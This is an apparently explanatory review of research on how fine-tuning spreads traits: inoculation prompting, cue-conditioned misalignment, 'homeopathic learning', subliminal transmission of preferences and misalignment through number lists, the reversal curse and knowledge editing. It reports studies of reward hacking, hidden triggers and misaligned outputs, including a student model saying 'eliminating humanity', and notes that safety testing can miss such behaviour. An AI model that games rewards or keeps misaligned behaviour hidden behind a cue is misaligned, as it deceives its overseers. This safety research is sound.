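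In one experiment, researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish under the prompt "You are Bob." The prompt reduced the spread of Spanish about as well as one that asked for Spanish outright, but only after the model had learned about Bob. A matching experiment with Alice, a character who wrote in capitals, worked less well. The wording of a prompt also matters. In fine-tuning on insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors prevented broad misalignment, while a nearly identical one that didn't mention them failed to prevent it.

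In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on code that cheats its tests, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreement with users about maths, and toxic replies on Reddit. Inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings, mostly without much loss of the intended skill. Unrelated instructions worked less well. The more strongly an instruction brought out the behaviour in the original model, the better it usually worked as an inoculation, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

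Those correlations support the surprise explanation, but there were exceptions. The instructions worked on the base model Qwen2-7B even though none of them made it cheat on code before training. They may have raised the probability of cheating by too little to show up in sampled answers. In the maths setting, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was right worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way, and it's hard to see why changing one word would affect surprise so much.

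Suppressing a bad answer also doesn't guarantee a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) found that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim. Most of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. When Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on coding problems with a flawed grader, the model cheated in 42% to 55% of answers after ordinary training, depending on the test prompt. Inoculation reduced this only to 23% to 45%, with large differences between runs. Their inoculation prompt both described the loophole and permitted its use, so the model didn't have to discover it.

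### How much of the effect comes from a fixed prompt?

Inoculation prompting, which asks for an unwanted behaviour during training to keep it from spreading, may work partly for reasons unrelated to that request. Riché and Warncke point out in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that any fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, can tie what a model learns to that prompt. This effect, which they call conditionalization, can limit the spread of wanted traits as well as unwanted ones. Rephrasing the prompt from one example to the next reduces the effect, so both wanted and unwanted traits spread more.

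An experiment by Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, gives a rough idea of the size. They trained Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice and tested it on other questions with no inoculation prompt:

| Prompt during training | Misaligned answers without that prompt |
|---|---|
| No inoculation prompt | 54.0% |
| One fixed inoculation prompt | 11.3% |
| The same prompt and 15 paraphrases | 24.2% |

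About 70% of the reduction remained when the prompt's wording varied, so most of the effect here probably came from the prompt's meaning. At a higher learning rate, though, even the fixed prompt had no clear benefit.

Inoculated models can also misbehave under prompts that merely resemble the training prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona that training on harmless biographical answers can produce, using the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when the user's message had the same format as the training data. With no system prompt, most of the inoculated models almost never did so, but they did nearly every time when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected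 characters", also brought out the persona at a substantial rate, so the model must be responding partly to the words themselves.

In an earlier control experiment, Betley and Warncke's team found that models trained on insecure code didn't become broadly misaligned when the code was requested for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this for GPT-4.1 on plain questions, but when they added similar text about preparing a class to the same questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed almost no effect, at 0.3%. The benign reason for the code had prevented general misalignment in both models, but GPT-4.1 still gave some misaligned answers when the prompt resembled its training data.

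Trained behaviour seems to leak more when the training answers differ from what the model would normally write. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on obviously false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt asking for such answers. When another model had written the answers, using that prompt again after training produced misaligned responses to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and similar or opposite prompts no longer had any effect. We would expect this if less surprising answers change the model less, although training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not clearly help.

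### When clean examples strengthen a conditional behaviour

Adding good examples to a harmful dataset usually makes a model look better on ordinary questions, but it can leave misalignment that appears when a prompt resembles the harmful data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat, and fewer than 0.4% of its answers to plain questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked the model to format its answers as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, the rate with the same prompt was still 22.3%.

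In several experiments, Clarke and colleagues found that a model learned almost nothing from certain examples alone, but learned a strong conditional habit from them once the researchers added clean examples. They call this homeopathic learning, after the false belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Training a model on outdated names for American birds can make it answer general questions as if it were the 19th century. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests that were preceded by the name Michael and answered with outdated bird names. The model then answered general questions in a 19th-century manner only 8.1% of the time when the prompt contained "Michael". The researchers then added 20,000 requests from James or Alice, answered with current bird names. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9% and stayed low for other names, although none of the added examples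 was old-fashioned. The language model that graded the answers was lenient, so the exact rates are less certain than the difference between them.

In another experiment, researchers instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers. The lists contained no German. A student model trained on 5,000 of them, all for requests mentioning Michael, never answered Michael in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training data, the student answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Repeating the original 5,000 examples for as many steps still produced no German, so extra training alone doesn't explain the change.

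The effect also occurs in image classifiers. The researchers fine-tuned a small network on images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 had the patch, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5%. Adding the same number of ordinary 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered it to 6.2%, so the kind of clean data matters more than the amount.

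In all these cases, the clean examples were very similar to the marked ones but lacked both the cue and the trait. General instruction data had no such effect in the bird experiment. In the German experiment, the habit disappeared when the researchers removed the names.

Inoculation marks bad training examples with a distinctive prompt, and adding clean examples without that prompt can make the bad behaviour more common when the prompt is present. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on reward-hacking answers under an inoculation prompt. With that prompt restored, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the original model. When the training data also included clean answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt, the rate with the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%. Under the assistant prompt, the rate stayed close to the original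 model's. Safety-testing a model trained only on the bad examples would therefore have underestimated their effect in a realistic mixture.

### A regression with two features

A small regression shows how clean data can do this. Suppose the engineer's 2,000 terse cooking answers all come from a recipe app with its own system prompt. Each training input has a feature of strength 3 for the cooking subject and a feature of strength 1 for the app's prompt. The subject is stronger because it affects the whole question and answer, while the prompt is only a short cue. The target is 1 for a terse answer and 0 for one of normal length.

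Any weights that satisfy 3a + b = 1 fit the terse answers exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches the smallest such weights, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The cooking subject then contributes 0.9 to the output and the prompt only 0.1.

Now the engineer adds cooking questions from outside the app, with answers of normal length. Their features are (3, 0) and their target is 0, so a must be 0 and b must be 1. The weights become (0, 1), and the cue's weight rises from 0.1 to 1:

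| Question | Features | Terseness after training on terse answers only | Terseness after adding normal-length answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, in the app | (3, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Cooking, outside the app | (3, 0) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Tax, in the app | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Tax, outside the app | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The normal-length answers keep cooking advice outside the app from becoming terse, as the engineer presumably wanted. But a tax question asked inside the app now gets a fully terse answer. Similarly, in the mixture of characters, good answers about cars shifted weight from the character that was malicious everywhere to the one that was malicious only in medicine.

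Clarke and colleagues use the same kind of model but penalise large weights. With these feature strengths, n terse examples, m normal-length ones and a penalty λ, their formula for the cue's share of the effect is

L = 1 / (1 + λ/n + λ/(λ/9 + m))

As λ approaches zero, L approaches 0.1 without normal-length examples and 1 with them, matching the weights above. A larger penalty makes the change gradual. When λ = 10 and n = 10, the cue's share is 0.09 with no normal-length examples, 0.34 with ten and 0.48 with 100. It can't exceed 0.5 however many normal-length examples are added, because ten terse examples aren't enough to overcome the penalty on the cue. This is consistent with the finding that clean data helps only when there are enough marked examples.

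The researchers also measured how far training had shifted the activations of two German-number students in the direction that an instruction to speak German produces. In the student trained without clean data, activations had moved 100 units in this direction for prompts with "Michael" and 51 for prompts with other names. In the student trained with clean data, they had moved 600 units for "Michael", while the movement for other names was almost at right angles to the German direction. The student trained without clean data had learned a slight tendency towards German that never appeared in its answers, as we would expect from the regression.

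The regression leaves several results unexplained. It predicts that marked examples alone should never attach much of the trait to the cue, but Gemma-3-4b-it learned the German habit from 50,000 or more of them without any clean data. Plain stochastic gradient descent did not transmit the habit at all, while optimisers from the Adam family did, although the runs with plain gradient descent may have trained too little. Homeopathic learning also did not appear with risky financial advice. Fairly small sets of that advice already made the model misaligned, and clean data mostly removed the misalignment from prompts without the cue.

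If the contrast between terse and normal-length examples determines which feature the model links to terseness, different normal-length examples should weaken the app as a cue. Adding normal-length answers to tax questions inside the app, with features (0, 1) and target 0, to the original terse examples gives weights of (1/3, 0), so terseness depends only on the cooking subject. If the data also includes normal-length answers to cooking questions outside the app, no pair of weights fits every example, and the model would need a third feature for the combination of cooking and the app.

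Two recent methods use contrast in roughly this way. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) adds an inoculation prompt to the bad examples and repeats a few clean ones under many different ordinary prompts. In six settings, the unwanted behaviour leaked less than with standard inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted behaviour. Mistaking bad examples for clean ones increased the leakage substantially, while mistaking clean examples for bad ones did little harm.

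*ContextLift* (2026) adds context sentences to safety examples. On three datasets, plain copies of the safety examples left misalignment at 22.1%, 39.8% and 59.1% when a prompt contained cues from the training data. Adding context sentences from everyday chats reduced these rates to 6.0%, 15.3% and 22.3%, and using sentences from the fine-tuning data removed more than half of the remaining misalignment. The models still gave bad advice on at least 92.9% of prompts in the training subject, so the safety examples weakened the link between misalignment and the context but left its link to the subject almost intact.

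## How traits pass through data that never mention them

Clarke and colleagues gave a model the habit of answering Michael in German by training it on lists of numbers that another copy of the model had written. Researchers call this kind of transfer subliminal learning. Cloud, Le and colleagues described it in 2025 and published a longer version in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

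### Owls in the numbers

The standard experiment uses two copies of one model. Researchers give the first copy, the teacher, a system prompt such as "You love owls" and ask it to continue short sequences of numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers in the requested format. Then they fine-tune the second copy, the student, on the remaining answers without the system prompt. Finally, they ask the student for its favourite animal.

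With GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher, according to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect with cats in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student named cats in 91.1% of answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a student of an unbiased teacher. Training on numbers therefore produces the preference only when the teacher has it.

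Malice can spread in the same way. In the *Nature* study, the student of a misaligned teacher said the best way to end suffering was "eliminating humanity". Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, trained a student on a malicious teacher's number lists, and 29.6% of its valid answers were misaligned. (Askin and colleagues had already passed misalignment to students through a teacher's next-token probabilities, but on ordinary text.)

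Favourite animals and trees are simple traits, which Cloud and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation in a Nature Asia press summary. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex ones. They steered Qwen3.6-27B to cheat in a chess environment where a player can win only by hacking the game, then trained student models on number lists it generated. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of an unsteered teacher, or of teachers steered in random directions, did so in at most 7.3%. Each rate comes from only 64 games per student, but the gap is far too large to be noise.

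Skills and conditional rules can also pass to the student. A teacher that had learned to count letters wrote answers to everyday instructions, and training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%. When a teacher answered in French only if the prompt contained a female name, students trained on its number lists answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on the others.

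The effect mostly disappears when teacher and student come from different base models. Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference did not transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the Qwen letter-counter's answers, and it scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Training Nemotron directly on the task raised its score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

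### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the shared starting point matters. Squared error gives the simplest version.

Both models start with weights θ₀, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount D. On a prompt x, the teacher's output changes by about JD, where J is the Jacobian for that prompt. The student hasn't changed yet, so JD is also the gap between the two models' outputs. If the student's loss is half the squared gap, averaged over the training prompts, one gradient step with learning rate η changes its weights by

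s ≈ η E[JᵀJD]

To see whether this step goes the teacher's way, we take its inner product with D:

D · s ≈ η E[DᵀJᵀJD] = η E‖JD‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so to first order the student moves either partly in the direction the teacher moved or at right angles to it.

The argument holds whatever the prompts are about, because they affect only J, and the result is a squared length for any J. The teacher's new weights slightly change its probabilities for numbers as well as for animals. A student with the same starting weights can copy the changes in the number probabilities by making some of the same changes to its own weights, and those also affect its answers about animals. Deleting every mention of owls from the data does not undo the changes in the number probabilities.

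If the teacher took a single small gradient step on some loss L, D points in the direction that lowers L fastest, so to first order the student's step can't raise L. For example, L might measure how badly a model predicts "owl" as its favourite animal, and the student could lower L without seeing a question about its favourite animal.

The three-weight linear model shows both the effect and its dependence on the starting weights. Training on (1,1,0) with target 1 moved the weights from zero to (0.5, 0.5, 0), which raised the output for (1,0,1) to 0.5. If this trained model is the teacher, a student that also starts at zero and learns only to output 0.5 for (1,0,1) ends with weights (0.25, 0, 0.25). The student then outputs 0.25 for (1,1,0), a quarter of the teacher's output, although it never trained on that input.

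A student that starts with weights (0, 0, 1) outputs 1 for (1,0,1), so training lowers that output to 0.5. The student's weights end at (−0.25, 0, 0.75), and its output for (1,1,0) falls from 0 to −0.25. This student has also moved closer to the teacher's weights. But most of the gap between them came from their different starting points, and closing part of it moved the student away from the trait.

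### What the theorem leaves open

The inner product can be zero, or positive and tiny, so the theorem gives no minimum size for the effect. It also covers only one small step. Over a long run the Jacobian changes, errors can build up, and a teacher that has taken thousands of steps no longer differs from θ₀ in the direction of a single gradient. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) studies teachers with a known steering vector and examines how an error barely detectable in one gradient can dominate the end of training.

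If a teacher's preference for owls comes only from its system prompt, its weights are identical to the student's, so D is zero. The theorem then applies only if some small weight change would have roughly the same effect as the prompt.

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small digit classifier, where the teacher's weights do change. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the first ten. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classifies real digits far better than chance.

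In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this 100 times with three extra outputs. The students averaged 55.3% accuracy, with individual runs between 26% and 76%. At each step, they compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would have taught it digits directly. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but their inner product was positive on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the component of the student's gradient that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10.1%, about chance, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

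That is good evidence that a weak alignment, sustained over many steps, causes the transfer. But it probably overstates how much of the transfer the alignment causes, because the researchers removed the component only when it helped and left it in place when it hurt, which biased the training against learning digits.

Li and colleagues tested whether students need to start from the teacher's initial weights. Students that shared those weights reached 75.2%, while students with different initial weights reached 9.5%. Updating only the layers below the outputs gave 73.1%, so the trait travels through the layers that both sets of outputs share. A third-party summary of the *Nature* paper, *Subliminal Learning*, reports new digit experiments in which transfer occurred between different initialisations, so shared initial weights may not be strictly necessary even in this setting.

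The training inputs affect the size of the step but can't reverse its direction. The digit student learned more from random noise than from real images of digits. In Qwen, students trained on number lists from a teacher that favoured cats showed a cat preference of 90.8%, compared with 63.1% for those trained on its continuations of gibberish and 34.3% for those trained on its answers to medical questions. Li and colleagues suggest that random inputs use more of the network, which would make JD larger.

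### Which tokens carry the trait

One explanation is that particular numbers carry the trait. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues found that raising a model's probability of "owl" also raises its probability of seemingly unrelated tokens such as "087", which they call entangled tokens. A model has far fewer activation dimensions than tokens in its vocabulary, so it can't set every token's logit independently. On this account, a teacher that loves owls writes "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to write "087" also becomes more likely to write "owl".

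Schrodi and colleagues then trained students without the entangled tokens, and the preference still transferred. They traced the transfer instead to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would continue a list differently. Hiding those positions from students during training eliminated the effect.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) raises another objection to entanglement. A cat-loving student never answers "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal. If training had only made the word more likely, it should appear in those answers too.

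Divergence tokens fit the theorem well. The quantity ‖JD‖² is a sum over positions in the text, and a position contributes only if the teacher's and student's predictions differ there. In a list of numbers, they hardly differ at most positions, so a few positions should supply most of the signal.

The theorem also assumes that the student trains on the teacher's full output. A student that trains on one sampled number per position gets the same training signal on average, but with a lot of noise. Dubiński and colleagues' French rule took about 90,000 lists to pass to students that learned from the teacher's probabilities. A student that learned from sampled numbers first answered a female name in French after about 3.4 million lists.

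### When transfer fails

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning, or with plain gradient descent in place of Adam. Both groups treated the effect as dependent on a particular training method.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) overturned most of this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng's team tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the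 preference strongly, and plain gradient descent worked too, given enough different examples. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) also achieved transfer without LoRA or an adaptive optimiser in *Subliminal Steering*, where they steered the teacher instead of prompting it.

Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that brought out the trait most strongly, so their transfer rates are near the maximum for each method, but comparisons between methods are still informative. Penalising large weight changes made transfer stronger in high-rank students, and new lists helped more than repeating old ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to fit the lists, whereas memorising them takes a more complicated change and gets harder with every new list. A similar explanation may apply to Drake and Eberstadt's small adapters, which spread misalignment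 more than large ones.

How often a trait appears can also depend on whether the system prompt matches the one used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. With that prompt, up to 97.9% of the student's answers contained "wolf", compared with 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

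### Shared weights or linked tokens?

Both explanations predict that traits will fail to pass between different base models, so this failure doesn't show which one is right. A different base model has different weights, and it probably links different numbers to owls too.

Other results support the shared-weights explanation. The trait passes between copies of the digit classifier, which has no vocabulary. It's also hard to see how a link between "owl" and "087" could transmit a rule about answering in French only after a female name. In the theorem, D can encode any trait the teacher has learned.

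The steering-vector account describes what happens inside the model and helps explain transfer from teachers that have only a system prompt. Blank and colleagues averaged the change that the prompt "You love cats" makes to a model's activations. When they added this vector to the original model, with no prompt, the model produced number lists that passed on the preference. When they removed it from a prompted teacher, nearly all the transfer stopped. Adding a fixed vector to a layer is equivalent to changing a set of biases (weights that add constants), so the vector can take the place of the missing D.

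The vector also helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen, the more strongly a vector could steer the original model towards an animal, the more the student came to prefer it (a correlation of 0.75). Vectors couldn't steer the model at all towards four animals, and none of those four preferences transferred. This pattern doesn't follow from either the theorem or the token account.

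But one vector accounts for only part of the change. Replacing the student's activation along its learned direction with the original model's removed only somewhat more than half of the preference. Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on unrelated text, from which it learned to predict the outputs of a small random network. On familiar kinds of input, a vector trained directly on that task explained 39% of the variation and the student explained 38%. On inputs halfway between the training values, the vector explained 11% and the student 29%.

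Some traits do pass between unrelated models. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary instructions, and the researchers remove answers that seem to hint at its preference. Later investigations found that people and language models could still detect faint traces of the preference by reading the remaining answers, so another model could learn it from their meaning. Feng and colleagues also saw weak transfer between different base models in subliminal learning itself, which is harder to explain. A useful test would be to pretrain two models on the same text from different initial weights. They should learn many of the same associations, so strong transfer between them would be evidence against the shared-weights account.

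## When new facts fail to spread and old skills survive

Fine-tuning a model on lists of numbers generated by another model that prefers owls can give it the same preference. Yet a model fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to learn that "B is A".

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about fictitious celebrities. In one set of 30 facts, the description came before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". In another set of 30, the name came first. When a question followed the training order, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0%. When the question reversed the order, accuracy was at most 0.1%.

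Low accuracy can hide a weak effect, such as the slight shift towards German in a student model that never answered in German. So Berglund and colleagues also compared log-probabilities. After name-first training, a model given a description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. Paraphrases, a larger dataset and extra facts shown in both orders didn't help. But models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

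GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry for real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because outsiders don't know how often each order of the names appeared in its training text.

The one-layer calculation for overlapping features suggests why this happens. Let a be the direction for the name and b the direction for the description, each of length 1. A training step that makes the name bring up the description adds s baᵀ to the layer's weights. On the input a, the output moves by s along b, as intended. On the input b, the reading of a rises by only

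s (a · b)²

When the cosine between the two directions is 0.05, the reverse fact gets 1/400 of the push that the forward fact gets. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, forward-only training leaves the weights for the reverse relation at exactly zero.

A model could still learn the general rule that such relations run both ways. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that even transformers with two or three layers can learn a relation's logic and apply it to new entities. This ability appears quite suddenly, once the models have seen enough examples. The paper attributes the reversal failures to left-to-right prediction instead. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) report a result consistent with this explanation. They trained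 a small model on 39,800 of 40,000 possible statements, so it saw nearly every fact in both directions. It still scored close to zero on the 200 held-out reversals.

Changing what the model has to predict works better. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024) also trained models on reversed text, with names kept intact. Coda-Forno's team showed Gemma-3 4B each fact with some words hidden and had it write out the full version, which raised its accuracy on reversed celebrity facts from near zero to 45.0%. When they never hid the name, accuracy fell back to zero. Inside the models trained this way, a linear classifier couldn't tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. The models had apparently stored the reverse as a second fact instead of learning that the first one holds in both directions.

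Reasoning in words partly overcomes this problem. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, taught Gemini 2.5 Flash new facts and then used RL to train it to recall and combine them before answering. The trained model did about as well on conclusions that combine two facts as a model with all the facts in its prompt. The skill also carried over to a second set of facts not used in the RL. Pure reversals stayed hard. The model could propose candidate names and check each one in the forward direction, but it often got the checks wrong.

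### Edited facts and their consequences

Researchers in knowledge editing, who try to change single facts by altering a model's weights directly, had encountered a related problem. Their usual tests checked whether the model had learned the new fact and kept unrelated ones. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether the model also updated other facts that should change as a result. For example, if a footballer moves to a club abroad, his country of residence should change too.

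Their benchmark covers six kinds of question about each edit. They counted only successful edits, and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Three editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy. Edits carried over to another name for the same person at least 86.8% of the time, but GPT-2 correctly answered only 14% to 39% of questions that combined the edited fact with another one. Putting the new fact in the prompt gave the best results overall.

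In most of the failures, the edit changed the model's other answers, but not in the way the new fact implied. Cohen's team read 200 wrong answers from an edited LLaMA model. The model avoided answering in 45% of them, made new mistakes in 34.5%, and repeated the old fact in only 20.5%.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for what it did follow. For each pair of facts, they calculated the cosine similarity between the gradients of the two answers' probabilities:

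GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

Here q is the question and a is its answer. This is closely related to the tangent kernel, but with the sizes of the gradients divided out. The related answer updated better when the gradients were more similar, with a correlation of up to 0.85.

Some of the mistakes are what we'd expect if an edit spreads to statements with similar gradients, whether or not they follow logically from it. After researchers edited models to make Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the models also completed "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the two statements had very similar gradients. When asked what language he speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria" again, because the gradient for "Syria" was closer to the edit's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. When the researchers edited a fact in one language and asked about it in another,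 gradient similarity was near zero and the models rarely gave the new answer.

The correlation may look stronger than it is. The results form two clusters, which Qin and colleagues think are successful and failed edits, so the correlation may partly reflect whether an edit worked. They also found no significant correlation for questions whose answers should have stayed the same, although the kernel ought to predict unwanted changes as well as wanted ones. Both editing methods they tested make targeted changes to a few layers, so ordinary fine-tuning could behave differently.

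### Memorised but unused

Ordinary fine-tuning has much the same problem. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on single facts from biomedical and academic databases, 1,000 at a time. The models could almost never give these facts correctly beforehand. The researchers then asked questions that needed two of the facts. For example, answering which drug targets the genes expressed in an embryo requires one fact about which gene the embryo expresses and another about which drug targets that gene.

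The models recalled 97% to nearly 100% of the single facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the two-step questions. Larger models did little better. Questions that asked what two entities had in common were much easier (77% to 98%), but the model had usually already memorised the answer for each entity.

Dai and colleagues think the new facts sit in the wrong layers. To answer in one pass, a model has to find the gene and then use it to find the drug. They believe middle layers combine these two steps, but that fine-tuning stores the new facts in early or late layers. Once the model can recite a fact, the loss is close to zero, so little gradient remains to move the information elsewhere.

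They tested this by copying the activations for the first entity's name from one layer into another while the model processed the question. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on two-step biomedical questions rose from 11.4% to 54.2%. The 54.2% is an upper bound because they counted a question as solved if any pair of layers worked, and the model's 36 layers give 1,296 pairs. As a control, they inserted activations from an unrelated question, and accuracy reached 18.4%. But the control kept each activation in its original layer, so each question had only 36 chances to be solved.

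A training experiment gives firmer support. During fine-tuning, the researchers added a penalty that pulled a middle layer's activations for the entity towards those of a later layer. Accuracy on two-step questions rose from 9.6% to 18.7% in the same Qwen model and from 13.2% to 15.7% in a Llama model of similar size, with almost no loss of recall. Applying the penalty to the words just before the entity had no effect. So the location of the information matters, though the models still got most questions wrong. Prompting the original fine-tuned Qwen model to reason in two written steps raised its accuracy to 28.8%, more than the penalty achieved.

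### Paris, Munich and the crab

Some new knowledge does spread. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) based new facts on a model's existing knowledge of which continent each place is in. They gave each continent a random animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia, and fine-tuned the model on statements that the emblem of Paris in a fictional novel is a crab. They did not tell the model that the animals stood for continents. They then asked it about places they had left out of the fine-tuning data, such as Munich.

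They did this for 70 relations in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but how well it handled the left-out cases varied greatly between relations. To explain the variation, they took the model before fine-tuning, reduced its activations for each place to 16 numbers, and trained a linear classifier to predict the continent from them.

The better this linear classifier worked, the more the new facts spread. The correlation across relations was between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model. How accurately the original model could state the old facts correlated less strongly with spread, at 0.63 to 0.74. The correlation between the classifier's performance and spread was still 0.70 to 0.82 after adjusting for that accuracy, the number of subjects and answers, and how often the subjects appear in pretraining text.

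The fine-tuned model's errors also matched the classifier's answers more often than chance would predict. If the model wrongly gave Munich a zebra, which stood for Asia, one can check whether the classifier also leaned towards Asia for Munich. The classifier's top three answers included the wrong answer in 21.5% of errors, against 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. For the original model's top three, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%.

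This fits the first-order account well. A step that raises "crab" for Paris should also raise it for places with similar activations, whether or not the model can name their continent. But both measures involve learning the categories from some places and testing them on others, so anything that makes a set of categories easy to learn will raise both. Mehri and Schütze didn't test whether changing how a relation is encoded changes the spread, which would be the obvious next experiment.

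### Vermilion water

A model can also apply a new fact where it doesn't belong. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained language models on short, mostly strange texts, one at a time, mixed in with ordinary training data. After training on a text that said people associate joy with the colour vermilion, the model was more likely to say that polluted water, sand and human skin were vermilion. The researchers call this priming. They measure it as the ratio of the word's probability after training to its probability before, averaged over prompts that share the text's theme but are otherwise unrelated to it.

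The researchers wrote 1,320 texts around 12 keywords and repeated the experiment with each text, in models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families. The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model, before training, gave to the keyword in the text. There was very little priming when that probability was above about one in 1,000. Below that level, priming increased as the keyword became less probable. Presenting a text three times, 20 training steps apart, was enough to produce this pattern. Priming was much weaker on prompts about a different theme, such as jobs instead of colours.

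Each keyword appeared in 110 different texts, so the pattern isn't just due to rare words having more room to grow. The size of the first gradient step doesn't explain it either, since the gradient on the keyword's logit has almost the same magnitude for a word with a probability of one in 1,000 (0.999) as for a word at one in 100,000 (0.99999). But the upward push lasts longer for the rarer word, because its logit has to rise by 11.5 to reach a probability of 50%, compared with 6.9 for the word at one in 1,000 and only 2.2 for a word that starts at 10%.

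Sun and colleagues tested a similar idea by checking whether texts that the model memorised more strongly also caused more priming. This was true in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and the researchers say they don't yet understand the mechanism.

A rewriting experiment provides better evidence that surprise itself matters. Researchers took the 48 texts that had caused the most priming and added intermediate phrases to make the keyword more predictable. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in the other two models, and the models still learned the original text. Other changes to the text could also have contributed, but other kinds of rewriting reduced priming less. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight updates reduced priming in PaLM 2 even more, by 96%, but nobody has explained why.

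### The wrapper account

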